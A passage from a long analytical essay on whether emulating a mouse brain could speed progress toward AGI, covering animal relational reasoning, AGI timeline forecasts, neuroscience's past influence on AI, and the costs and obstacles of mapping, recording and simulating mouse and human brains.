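Other commentators think the difference comes mostly from symbols. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie point out that the four chimpanzees who passed had all been trained to use symbols, while the fifth had not. Three-year-old children respond at random too, but they do much better if the experimenter uses a word such as "double", or even a made-up one. Gentner and Christie conclude that humans are born with the potential for relational thought and need language and culture to realise it. However, the orangutans and the gorilla passed without symbol training, so symbols can't be necessary.

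Penn and colleagues have a different objection to explanations based on language. They describe a man with brain damage who could neither produce nor understand sentences, and who had lost words such as "beliefs" and "wants". He still looked after his family's finances and passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding other minds. Gentner and Christie answer that he had learned the relevant concepts through language before he lost it, which seems right. His case shows that people can reason after losing the ability to use sentences, but not that they could have learned to reason without ever having had language.

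Several commentators describe animals that Penn and colleagues overlooked. Pepperberg's parrot, Alex, could look at two objects that were new to him and answer "What's same?" or "What's different?" with "color", "shape", "matter" or "none". Without further training, he also answered "none" when she asked which of two equally large objects was bigger. A general sense of variety wouldn't tell him which attribute two objects shared, so his answers are good evidence against the claim that an animal's idea of sameness never extends beyond the task in which it was learned. But he was comparing things he could see, and his answers don't show that he understood roles.

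Louis Herman and colleagues taught a dolphin called Akeakamai an artificial language of gestures that included instructions to take one object to another. When they first gave her longer sequences that also specified where the objects were, she carried them out correctly without more training. She had to use the order of the gestures to work out which object to move and which was the destination. This comes closer to a grasp of roles than anything in the matching experiments.

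Many of the best results come from single animals, such as Sarah, Alex and Akeakamai, who all had years of unusual training. Individual monkeys also vary. In *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (2011), a capuchin called Roberta outperformed the others and made the shortest runs of errors, a pattern consistent with testing guesses about what earned a reward. One animal's success is enough to show that a brain of that kind can do something, but the result needs to be repeated because the animal may have picked up cues that its trainers didn't notice.

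Some researchers also disagree about what "kind" means. Gordon Burghardt borrows an example from the philosopher Mortimer Adler, in which ice and water differ in kind even though the difference comes from a gradual change in temperature. Penn and colleagues themselves say that all differences in biology are ultimately a matter of degree. Thomas Suddendorf adds that the gap looks wide partly because the species in between have died out. These points are compatible with a very large difference between living mice and living humans.

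### From behaviour to missing mechanisms

An animal can fail a test for reasons other than a missing mechanism, so none of these experiments shows that a mouse's brain lacks one. Elizabeth Hallinan and Valerie Kuhlmeier note that children under three fail many of the same tasks. If psychologists had only studied children younger than two, they would have had no reason to think that humans reason about relations in a special way. Those children pass when they are older, while the rhesus monkeys didn't improve after thousands of trials, so the monkeys' failure is better evidence of a real limit. It doesn't show what causes that limit.

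Most of the evidence comes from primates and birds rather than rodents, as Herman and colleagues complain. Conclusions about mice are inferred from it, on the assumption that a mouse can't do what a chimpanzee can't. Neuroscientists who work with rodents mostly agree about the upper limit of rodent cognition. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *9 challenges of modelling cognitive mechanisms in rodents* (2023), Loren Frank says that nobody will get close to language, higher-order thinking or mathematical thinking by studying rats. But Peter Dayan says that rodents seem smarter as researchers design better tasks for them, and that they can now learn some tasks that people would consider very complicated for a monkey.

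Ning-long Xu gives the opposite warning, that an animal often finds a way to earn the reward without using the process the experimenter wants to study. An emulation would make this easier to check. If an emulated mouse passed a matching task, a researcher could look for cells that track how varied the display is, hold their activity constant, and see whether the mouse still chose correctly.

Two commentators, José Luis Bermúdez and Derek Bickerton, object that when Penn and colleagues say humans can "reinterpret" relations and animals can't, they only rename the difference without explaining it. Penn and colleagues do have a possible mechanism, a computer model called LISA. It has one set of units for roles and another for the things that fill them, and it links a role to its filler by activating both at the same moment. To represent "John loves Mary", it activates "lover" together with "John",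 and then "beloved" together with "Mary". The same units can therefore represent John in "Mary loves John", where his role is different. For long-term storage, LISA uses a simpler system that fuses each role with whatever fills it. Penn and colleagues think animals may have only something like this simpler system. They expect to find the human addition in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but the model shows only that such a mechanism could work.

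Even if mice lack this mechanism, the ones they share with humans could still be useful for AGI. Penn and colleagues think that many animals form separate memories of particular events, update them after a single experience, combine simpler representations into more complex ones, and use general patterns to make decisions about things that aren't in front of them. They describe the human ability as built on top of all this. They call their lack of a complete model of animal cognition the "most glaring weakness" in their hypothesis, and a mouse emulation could help them build that model.

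### A strong version and a weak version

The objection to mouse emulation comes in two versions.

**The strong version of this argument is that a mouse lacks the core of general intelligence.** On this view, intelligence is general because reasoning about roles lets people apply what they learn in one area to another that looks completely different. A mouse has only skills tied to things it can perceive. Emulating its brain might teach engineers how to build robots that move well and learn quickly from rewards, but a larger system built on the same principles would only get better at the kinds of things a mouse can do. To learn about general intelligence from a brain, engineers would need to emulate a human's, or perhaps an ape's.

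**The weak version is that a mouse lacks one component.** The emulation would then supply much of the design, and engineers would have to get the missing component somewhere else. The progress of language models suggests they might not need a brain for it, and Hummel and Holyoak built the first version of LISA in the 1990s without emulating anything. A mouse emulation could still contribute abilities AI lacks, such as learning from a few trials. But the weak version also rules out the simplest form of the forecast, in which making the mouse's brain bigger is enough to reach AGI.

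*Darwin's mistake* contains support for both the strong and the weak version. Penn and colleagues say that the difference affects nearly every domain of thought, which sounds like the strong version. But they attribute much of it to a single "supermodule" that other parts of the mind use, which sounds like the weak one. The second point matters more for deciding whether to emulate a mouse, because a part can be essential to human intelligence and still be fairly easy to add.

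The weak version therefore seems more plausible, but it holds only if few parts are missing. Michael Tetzlaff and Peter Carruthers argue that humans have many special learning mechanisms, including separate ones for understanding minds, physical forces and language. If so, engineers who added relational reasoning to a mouse's design would still have many other mechanisms to add.

The new part would also have to work with what the mouse already has. Bickerton suggests that it couldn't. He proposes that an animal has no single representation of a leopard, only separate representations of how it looks, sounds and smells, each linked directly to the animal's escape response. If he is right, a relational component would have nothing suitable to work on, and the weak version would turn into the strong one. Penn and colleagues disagree, because they think animals already have distinct representations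 that they can combine. Researchers could test this by letting an emulated mouse see, hear and smell the same predator on separate occasions, and checking whether all three activate the same group of cells before the mouse starts to run. If so, the researchers could then test whether the mouse uses that activity for anything besides escaping.

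## The case that the insight would come too late or add little

Some people think a mouse emulation could teach engineers something true about general intelligence and still make no difference to AGI. They expect machine learning to produce AGI before anyone has finished a mouse emulation and studied it. They also think neuroscience has contributed so little to AI in recent years that even a timely insight would save developers very little work.

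### When forecasters expect AGI

Current forecasts run from 2027 to the second half of the century. The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events. It defines AGI as a system people can buy that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall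 chance of AGI by 2050 on these figures is about 40% (half of 80%).

At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system so good that an AI company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, although they urgently call for a pause themselves.

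Their forecasts have changed quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers. In the project's August update, Brendan Halstead gave that milestone a 60% chance of being reached by January 2030. By November, the whole group expected the harder milestone in 2027.

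The main reason was a report from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks shorter forecasts are right but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, so the model could easily be wrong about 2027 as well.

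Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, falls in between. In July 2026 its list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system". TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports an earlier forecast of a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. As 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* explains, the Metaculus definition is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other AI. It is also too loose because it doesn't require a system to pursue long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

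Small changes in the question can matter more than the choice of forecaster. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. They gave 2042 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, found that people still disagree widely when they share a definition and look at the same data. Few forecasts of this kind have reached their target dates, so nobody knows whose method works best.

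| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (April–May 2026) | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost, and most of the panel agrees | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Portfolio.hu, AI researchers (December 2024) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
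| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

According to a 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, posted on the forum LessWrong, imaging a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about four years. A project of that size started now would finish imaging around the end of 2030 and would still have to trace the neurons, build the model and learn something from it. More microscopes would shorten the imaging but not the later steps. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AGI will probably arrive first by several years. If the Metaculus forecast is right, researchers might have two years between the last image and AGI. Only the expert panel's dates leave plenty of time.

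Those later dates come from people who have recently been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. For example, the median expert in the panel's own survey expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

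On this evidence, a mouse emulation would more likely than not come too late, although people can underestimate next year's AI test scores and still be right about how long the last steps to AGI will take. The best chance of an emulation arriving in time is a long pause in AI development or a failure of present methods.

### What $100 million of emulation research would add

The LessWrong memo also estimates how much emulation research would speed up AI. The estimate appears in the appendices, which the memo's author describes as mostly written by the language model Claude. Claude also helped write the main text. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the inputs are rough guesses.

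The estimate multiplies two fractions. The first is neuroscience's share of AI progress, for which the memo's central figure is 3%. The second is the share of relevant neuroscience that a $100 million project would represent. With relevant spending at $1–2 billion a year, this is about 7%. So:

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021, and 0.0021 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The memo's reasoning implies that a single payment of $100 million would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days in total, although the memo labels the figure as 0.8 days for each year until AGI. If AGI is ten years away rather than five, neuroscience has twice as long to contribute, but the $100 million is half as large a share of total neuroscience spending over that time, so the two effects cancel. A project would have to spend $100 million every year to gain 0.8 days per year.

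The memo also considers the possibility of less gradual progress, in which AI is missing something fundamental, present methods stall, and studying brains is the fastest way forward. It assumes a 20% chance per decade of an insight that saves five years. The average saving is then 0.2 × 5 = 1 year per decade, or 10%, which the memo calls generous. The table shows the result of the same calculation for that 10%.

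| Case | Neuroscience's share of AI progress | Project's share of neuroscience | AGI comes sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days |
| Central | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
| High | 10% | 10% | 4 days |
| Breakthrough | 10% | 7% | 2.6 days |

The memo gives inconsistent figures for world spending on relevant neuroscience, elsewhere ranging from $0.5 billion to $4 billion a year. With the central figure of 3%, the gain is 2.2 days at the lowest spending figure and about a quarter of a day at the highest, still far short of months.

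The more serious problem is that the estimate measures what an extra $100 million would do, not what a finished mouse emulation would be worth. The effect of the extra money is what matters to someone deciding whether to give it or worrying that it would speed up AI. But suppose a finished emulation would supply half of the breakthroughs in the memo's generous case. It would then have a 10% chance of saving five years, or an average saving of six months. If there were only a one-in-five chance of finishing and studying it before AGI arrived, the average would fall to about five weeks, which is still far more than 2.6 days. Both the half and the one-in-five chance are made up, but the example shows how much depends on whether a working emulation would reveal things that ordinary neuroscience can't.

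The estimate also assumes that every dollar spent on neuroscience buys the same amount of progress, which may not be true of emulation. A map of a tenth of a mouse's brain might be worth much less than a tenth as much as a complete map, because many circuits would extend beyond the mapped region. In that case, the first $100 million would achieve less than the memo estimates and the last $100 million would achieve much more. But if a partial emulation revealed a general learning rule, most of the value would come from the early spending.

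### What AI has taken from neuroscience

The 3% comes partly from a list of 20 important ideas in machine learning. According to the memo, neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, the neural network itself (1958) and the convolutional network (1989), and weakly influenced five more. It had no significant influence on the other 13, including backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's parameters. If each weak influence counts as half, neuroscience gets 4.5 out of 20, or about 22%. The memo puts neuroscience's share at 20% over the whole history and about 5% over the past 15 years, with almost no contribution in the last five. Its final estimate is an average of 3%, with zero as the single most likely value.

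A list like this gives every idea equal weight, so the neural network counts no more than a slightly better way of training one, even though nearly everything else on the list depends on it. But the strong influences are all old, and even some of the famous cases are weaker than they look.

Convolutional networks look for the same small pattern at every position in an image. Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats helped inspire the design, as Zador and colleagues emphasise. But the network uses the same set of connection strengths at every position, and a brain has no known way to keep distant synapses identical. In a 2024 paper cited in the memo, the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman points out that convolutional networks have relied on this biologically implausible assumption from the start. He argues that in most of the standard examples, ideas flowed mainly from AI to neuroscience.

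**Temporal-difference learning** is the prediction-error rule from the maze example. Zador and colleagues trace reinforcement learning to studies of animal behaviour and of neural activity during learning, but for this rule the dates fit only the behavioural studies. Richard Sutton published it in 1988, drawing on behavioural psychology and on dynamic programming, a mathematical method for planning a series of decisions. AI researchers had been using the rule for years when Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons seem to signal this kind of error.

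The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind today's language models. In a step called attention, it calculates how relevant the other words are to each word and combines information from them accordingly. Zador and colleagues say that attention-based networks were "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain. The memo likewise counts the brain as a weak influence on attention, but finds no such influence on the transformer as a whole. Zador and colleagues also acknowledge that much of machine learning is "following its own path", and that only a minority of researchers use newer findings about the brain. They consider this a missed opportunity.

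AI researchers may have borrowed little from neuroscience because it has little they need, or because neuroscientists don't yet understand brains well enough to offer more. The list is consistent with both explanations. All 20 ideas date from before anyone had a complete map of an adult fly's brain, let alone a working copy of a mammal's. The list is good evidence about what ordinary neuroscience will probably contribute over the next few years, but weaker evidence about what an emulation would.

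The memo's other argument for a low figure compares budgets. AI research and development costs $100–200 billion a year, while relevant neuroscience costs about 2% as much. If neuroscience contributed much more than 2% of AI progress, companies would be making an expensive mistake by not funding more of it. This isn't very convincing, because neuroscientists publish most of what they find, and companies have little reason to fund even valuable research if they can use the results for free. The memo itself suggests that companies may neglect speculative research because they want quick results.

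### If present methods stall

Koene replies that emulation is a hedge, so it should be judged mainly by its value if machine learning falls short. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose argument Koene builds on, measures progress in tenfold increases in effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms. In 2024 he expected about five of these increases in four years and more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, gave 1 to 1.5 of these increases per decade at its best.

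Companies can't repeat most of these gains. They can raise spending from a million dollars to a hundred billion or more, but after that it can't grow much faster than the economy. They can switch only once to chips designed for AI. Algorithms should also improve more slowly once most of the best technical people are working on them. Aschenbrenner therefore expects slow progress after the early 2030s. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, Koene argues, reaching it by scaling alone would probably cost more than hiring human researchers to do the same work. Developers would need new ideas, and some might have to come from the brain.

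He prefers emulation to neuroscience in general because he thinks the missing ideas may concern how different parts of the brain work together. Researchers who study only the visual cortex, or only the regions that store a new memory after one experience, could miss what these parts make possible in combination. If he is right, partial emulations would be a poor fallback, since they leave out most of the parts that have to work together.

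Machine learning hasn't stalled so far. In March 2025, Todd expected four drivers of progress to keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing power while they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. All four have kept working since. But this isn't strong evidence against Koene, because the slowdown he wants to hedge against isn't expected until the early 2030s.

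A long stall in machine learning would make the memo's estimate too low. The breakthrough case assumes that an insight saves five years, but if the field would otherwise be stuck for 20 years, the same insight could save all 20. A stall would also leave more time to finish the emulation. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, there is roughly a 60% chance that most of its panel won't agree by 2050 that AGI exists, so AGI could well come late.

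However, AGI could come late for reasons that emulating a mouse's brain wouldn't address, such as regulation or a shortage of chips. Even if the obstacle were a missing idea, AI researchers might find it without looking at a brain, as they found most of the ideas on the memo's list. The hedge helps only if the idea is in the mouse's brain and emulation is the quickest way to get it. It seems reasonable as a small bet, but it doesn't make the original forecast likely.

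### What brains may still have that AI lacks

The strongest argument that current AI is missing an idea is that it struggles to learn from little data. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, whereas animals can learn a good deal from a few experiences. According to TechBullion, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, puts AGI about ten years away because current AI agents aren't close to general capability.

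Forecasters who expect AGI soon also take some of these limits seriously. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland gave limited data as a reason to expect AGI slightly later than the group's model forecast, especially if synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training, proves unreliable. Halstead suggested that "epistemics and alignment" might improve more slowly than technical skill and become the bottleneck. A mouse emulation might help with the data problem, but it's hard to see how it would help with epistemics or alignment.

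These limits would matter most if they stopped progress, but so far developers have worked around them. Needing a lot of data is a smaller problem when companies can collect or generate more. It becomes serious where examples are scarce or slow to produce, as with long research projects and physical skills.

A mouse might also need little data because it is born with useful wiring, which engineers can't easily copy. Zador and colleagues argue that animals are born with most of the skills they need, or can learn them quickly because evolution has prepared them. If a mouse learns a maze in seven visits mainly because its brain already has circuits suited to navigation, a program with only the mouse's learning rule might need thousands. Researchers could test this by emulating a newborn mouse, scrambling its inborn wiring while leaving the learning rule alone, and counting how many more visits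 it needed. If the number rose enormously, engineers would have to copy the inborn wiring too, and much of that would be specific to the life of a mouse.

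## How soon a mouse could be emulated, and how much later a human

Experiments like these require a mouse emulation. In his 2026 Asimov Press article, Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s. If he is right, researchers would have roughly ten to fifteen years to learn from the mouse emulation before a human one exists.

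His margins of error are very wide, partly because the three parts of the work are at different stages. Mapping a mouse's wiring is getting cheaper quickly, and computers can probably already run a model of that size. Recording what a mouse's neurons do is much harder, because light doesn't travel far enough through the brain.

### Mapping the wiring

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping every neuron in a mouse's brain could take up to 17 years, according to Asimov Press. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading, in which people correct errors made by the software that traces the neurons, would cost another $7–21 billion.

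Proofreading takes so much work because neurons are long and the slices are thin. An axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's signals) 1 mm long passes through 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart. If the tracing software made an error once in every 10,000 images, fewer than 1% of such axons would be traced correctly. The software sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or joins two neurons together. Correcting these errors takes a person 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, but can take 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron.

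Schons now thinks that about five years and $100 million would be enough to map a mouse. He bases this on three advances.

The first is expansion microscopy, which enlarges the tissue so that a weaker microscope will do. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres, and the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide. Technicians embed a slice of brain in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. If the gel swells 16-fold in each direction, details 16 nanometres apart end up about 250 nanometres apart. Zanichelli and colleagues describe LICONN, a 2025 method that traced neurons this way about as accurately as the best electron microscope methods. Coloured labels also distinguished synapses that excite from those that inhibit, which is hard to do with electron microscope images.

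LICONN is still slow. It took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain. Another expansion microscopy system is 56 times faster and costs only $175,000–250,000, but its images are too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's resolution, one microscope could image a mouse brain in about seven years.

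The second advance is protein barcoding, from the non-profit E11 Bio. Viruses carry the genes for 18 proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. Technicians stain the proteins in turn, and software uses the combinations to match pieces of the same neuron, even across a gap of hundreds of microns. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, automatic tracing with barcodes was eight times as accurate as tracing with a single colour.

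If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible barcodes. On average, about 270 of a mouse's neurons would share each barcode, so the software would also have to use their positions to tell them apart. A bigger problem is getting the genes into every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches only 5–20% of brain cells when injected into the blood, and barcodes can't help with the neurons it misses.

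The third is PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025. It uses a neural network trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons to recognize what a real neuron looks like, including how it branches and curves. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the result is, and PATHFINDER rejects unlikely joins. According to Asimov Press, this cuts human proofreading time about 80-fold, allowing a proofreader to cover 67,200 cubic microns an hour.

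Even so, $100 million looks too low. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 still leaves $88–263 million. The hourly rate leads to a similar conclusion. A mouse brain is about 500 billion cubic microns, so proofreading it would take 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of human work, about 740 people would need to work full-time for five years. Schons's estimate later in the same article seems more realistic. It puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, even assuming that proofreading will be almost fully automated.

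Estimates of imaging time vary too. The LessWrong memo's figure of four years with 20 electron microscopes comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who calculate that a mouse brain contains 500 million billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) at a resolution of 10 nanometres. A top microscope can average 200 million voxels a second, so one machine would take about 80 years. The memo describes the four-year scan as if it had already happened, but it is an optimistic projection. Elsewhere in their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues say that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40–50 microscopes, or at least 200 microscope-years.

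### What researchers have mapped so far

The MICrONS map covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which is still the largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed at a resolution that shows individual synapses. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the images take up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes). By January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons. Before mapping the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, over nearly 20 hours in total, so researchers can compare wiring and activity in the same animal.

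Two projects are now trying to map pieces about ten times larger, each up to 10 mm³, or 2–3% of the brain. A Harvard-led team that includes Google Research is working on the hippocampus, and the Allen Institute is leading work on a circuit linking the cortex to deeper regions. Both began with money from a $150 million programme that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023. Zanichelli and colleagues say that changes in NIH priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected the $33 million hippocampus project, although the technical work appears to be continuing without NIH support.

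The NIH programme aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033, so a map in the early 2030s would probably need a separate, well-funded effort.

### Recording the activity

Besides the connectome, modellers need recordings of neural activity. The largest recordings of a living mouse at single-neuron resolution cover up to a million neurons, about 1.4% of the neurons in its brain. They come from the upper part of the cortex, in a mouse whose head is fixed in place. The microscope measures each neuron only twice a second, although neurons can fire 50 times a second or more.

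Faster methods record far fewer neurons. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins whose brightness changes with a neuron's voltage, has recorded about 300 spiking neurons at 400 images a second for 20 minutes. Electrodes can record more, but they damage the tissue they pass through. When a mouse is free to move, researchers can image only about a thousand neurons at once.

The main physical limit is that brain tissue scatters light. Beyond a depth of about 1–1.5 mm, a microscope cannot distinguish single cells, so it cannot record them in the deeper cortex or anywhere beneath it. Researchers are testing chemicals that make living tissue more transparent, but Zanichelli and colleagues think no existing or easily foreseeable technology will record all of a mouse's neurons at once.

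Recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second. Recording a million neurons twice a second provides 2 million, which is 7,000 times too few. The capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 55 years.

A mouse emulation in the 2030s therefore depends on working out what most neurons do without recording their activity. Researchers plan to start with flies and young zebrafish, in which they can measure wiring, molecules and activity together, and learn to predict activity from wiring and molecules. They would then apply the same method to a mouse's connectome.

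This may not work. Very different settings for the neurons and synapses can produce the same activity, so researchers can't find the right settings just by watching. They also have to switch neurons on and off and measure how the others respond. In his Asimov Press article, Schons calls the approach speculative and is surprised that so few people have explored it. If it fails, researchers could have a cheap, complete map of a mouse's brain and still be unable to emulate it.

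### Running the model

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Schons estimates that about 20 of today's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for AI, could run a mouse brain made of the simplest possible neurons. The Fugaku supercomputer has run a much more detailed model, though only of the cortex. That model has 9 million neurons, only about 13% of the mouse's total, mainly because it leaves out the cerebellum, which has about 52 million.

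Running a model of this size doesn't show that it behaves like a mouse's cortex. Its wiring doesn't come from a connectome, so no neuron in the model corresponds to a particular neuron in a real mouse. Researchers can therefore compare overall patterns of activity, but not individual neurons.

A model can match overall patterns of brain activity and still be wrong in other ways, as an earlier one from the Allen Institute shows. In 2020, researchers built a model of a column of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. They tuned it to match recordings from real mice, checking how fast different kinds of neuron fired and how strongly they preferred particular directions of movement. In 2023, another team found that the flow of electrical current in the model didn't match recordings. To fix this, they had to adjust the connection strengths and add feedback connections.

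Speed is another problem. Large simulations run on many processors, which spend much of their time waiting for signals from one another. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. Their human-sized model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. If a mouse emulation ran 100 times slower than a mouse, a one-minute visit to a maze would take under two hours, which is fast enough for many experiments. But a month of the mouse's life would take more than eight years, so researchers couldn't study how it learns over long periods.

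### Dates and costs

Schons's dates depend on someone first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons. He expects this in three to eight years, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) gives the same range for the fly and the zebrafish. The table shows his estimates from Asimov Press.

| Milestone | When | Cost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
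| Fly or larval zebrafish emulation | In 3–8 years | About $100 million | Not given |
| First mouse connectome | About 5 years of work | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions | Not given |
| First mouse emulation | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
| First human emulation | By the late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 10 times the cost, 20–50 more years |

If a mouse brain is emulated in the mid-2030s and human emulation is delayed by 50 years, the gap between them would be more than 60 years. If only mouse emulation is delayed, there would be almost no gap, but this is unlikely because a human project would probably rely on methods that researchers had tested on mice.

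A mouse emulation also needs funding. It would cost about $1 billion, while world funding for basic neuroscience has averaged about $0.5 billion a year, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

According to the LessWrong memo, Schons's dates apply to a brain whose synapses never change. Schons's own standard requires plasticity, but if the memo is right, an emulated mouse that can learn would come later than those dates. Researchers would first have to grow many neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and measure how their molecules change. The memo puts the cost at about $100 million for a million such measurements and $5–10 billion for 100 million, but nobody knows how many they would need.

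In March 2026, Eon Systems, which has demonstrated a simulated fly, set a target of emulating a mouse within two years. It looks very unlikely to produce a faithful emulation in that time. Imaging the brain would take 80 microscope-years on an optimistic estimate, so finishing by March 2028 would have required 40 electron microscopes running from the first day, with no time left to trace the neurons or build the model. The NIH programme aims to have scanned only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by then. Eon could still produce something less complete, such as a simulation with partly guessed wiring.

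Earlier projects also give reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union later pursued related goals in its Human Brain Project, with about €1 billion over a decade. Schons says that Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected. Blue Brain's most significant recent model covers 36 mm³ of rat cortex, and the modellers had to infer the wiring from where neurons come close to each other.

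### From a mouse to a human

Mapping time grows with brain volume. If we take a mouse brain to be 500 mm³ and a human brain to be 1.2 million mm³, the human brain is 2,400 times as large. The table applies the rates above to both brains.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging by electron microscope | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |
| Imaging at LICONN's speed | 370 microscope-years | 900,000 microscope-years |
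| Imaging at LICONN's resolution with optics 56 times faster | 7 microscope-years | 16,000 microscope-years |
| Raw images at 10 nanometres | 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes) | 2,000–2,800 exabytes |
| Proofreading with PATHFINDER | 7.4 million hours | 18 billion hours |
| GPUs for the simplest neurons | 20 | 20,000 |

At PATHFINDER's present rate, a million people would need about nine years to proofread a human brain. A human connectome therefore requires software that makes almost no mistakes, but a project with enough money could finish a mouse connectome with existing tools.

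For Schons's human date to hold, the cost of processing each cubic millimetre of brain would have to halve about every two years from 2035 to 2048. This assumes that a human emulation costs $30 billion, or 30 times as much as the mouse, and that costs grow with volume. Since the human brain has 2,400 times the volume of the mouse's, the cost per cubic millimetre would have to fall by a factor of 2,400 / 30 = 80 in those 13 years.

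Costs have historically fallen more slowly. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome in 1986 and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so the cost halved about every five years on average. At that pace, an 80-fold fall would take more than 30 years and delay the human emulation to around 2070.

This comparison is rough, since worms and zebrafish have different neurons and some emulation costs don't depend on a brain's size. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with PATHFINDER. But a mouse project would already be using PATHFINDER, so the next 80-fold improvement would have to come from something else.

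Living human brains are also harder to study. Researchers can't give people the genetic sensors and light-controlled neurons that they use in mice. They mostly rely on patients who need brain surgery. In one such study, a single probe recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. If a method for predicting activity from structure works in mice, it might also work in humans, which would shorten the interval between mouse and human emulation. But researchers would have far fewer human recordings to check it against.

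### How advanced AI could shorten the interval

All these dates are based on the assumption that people do most of the work. The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that human emulation could arrive several years after AGI, but probably not within several months. In the memo's most optimistic schedule, however, the whole process takes about six months, with almost no gap between mouse and human emulation.

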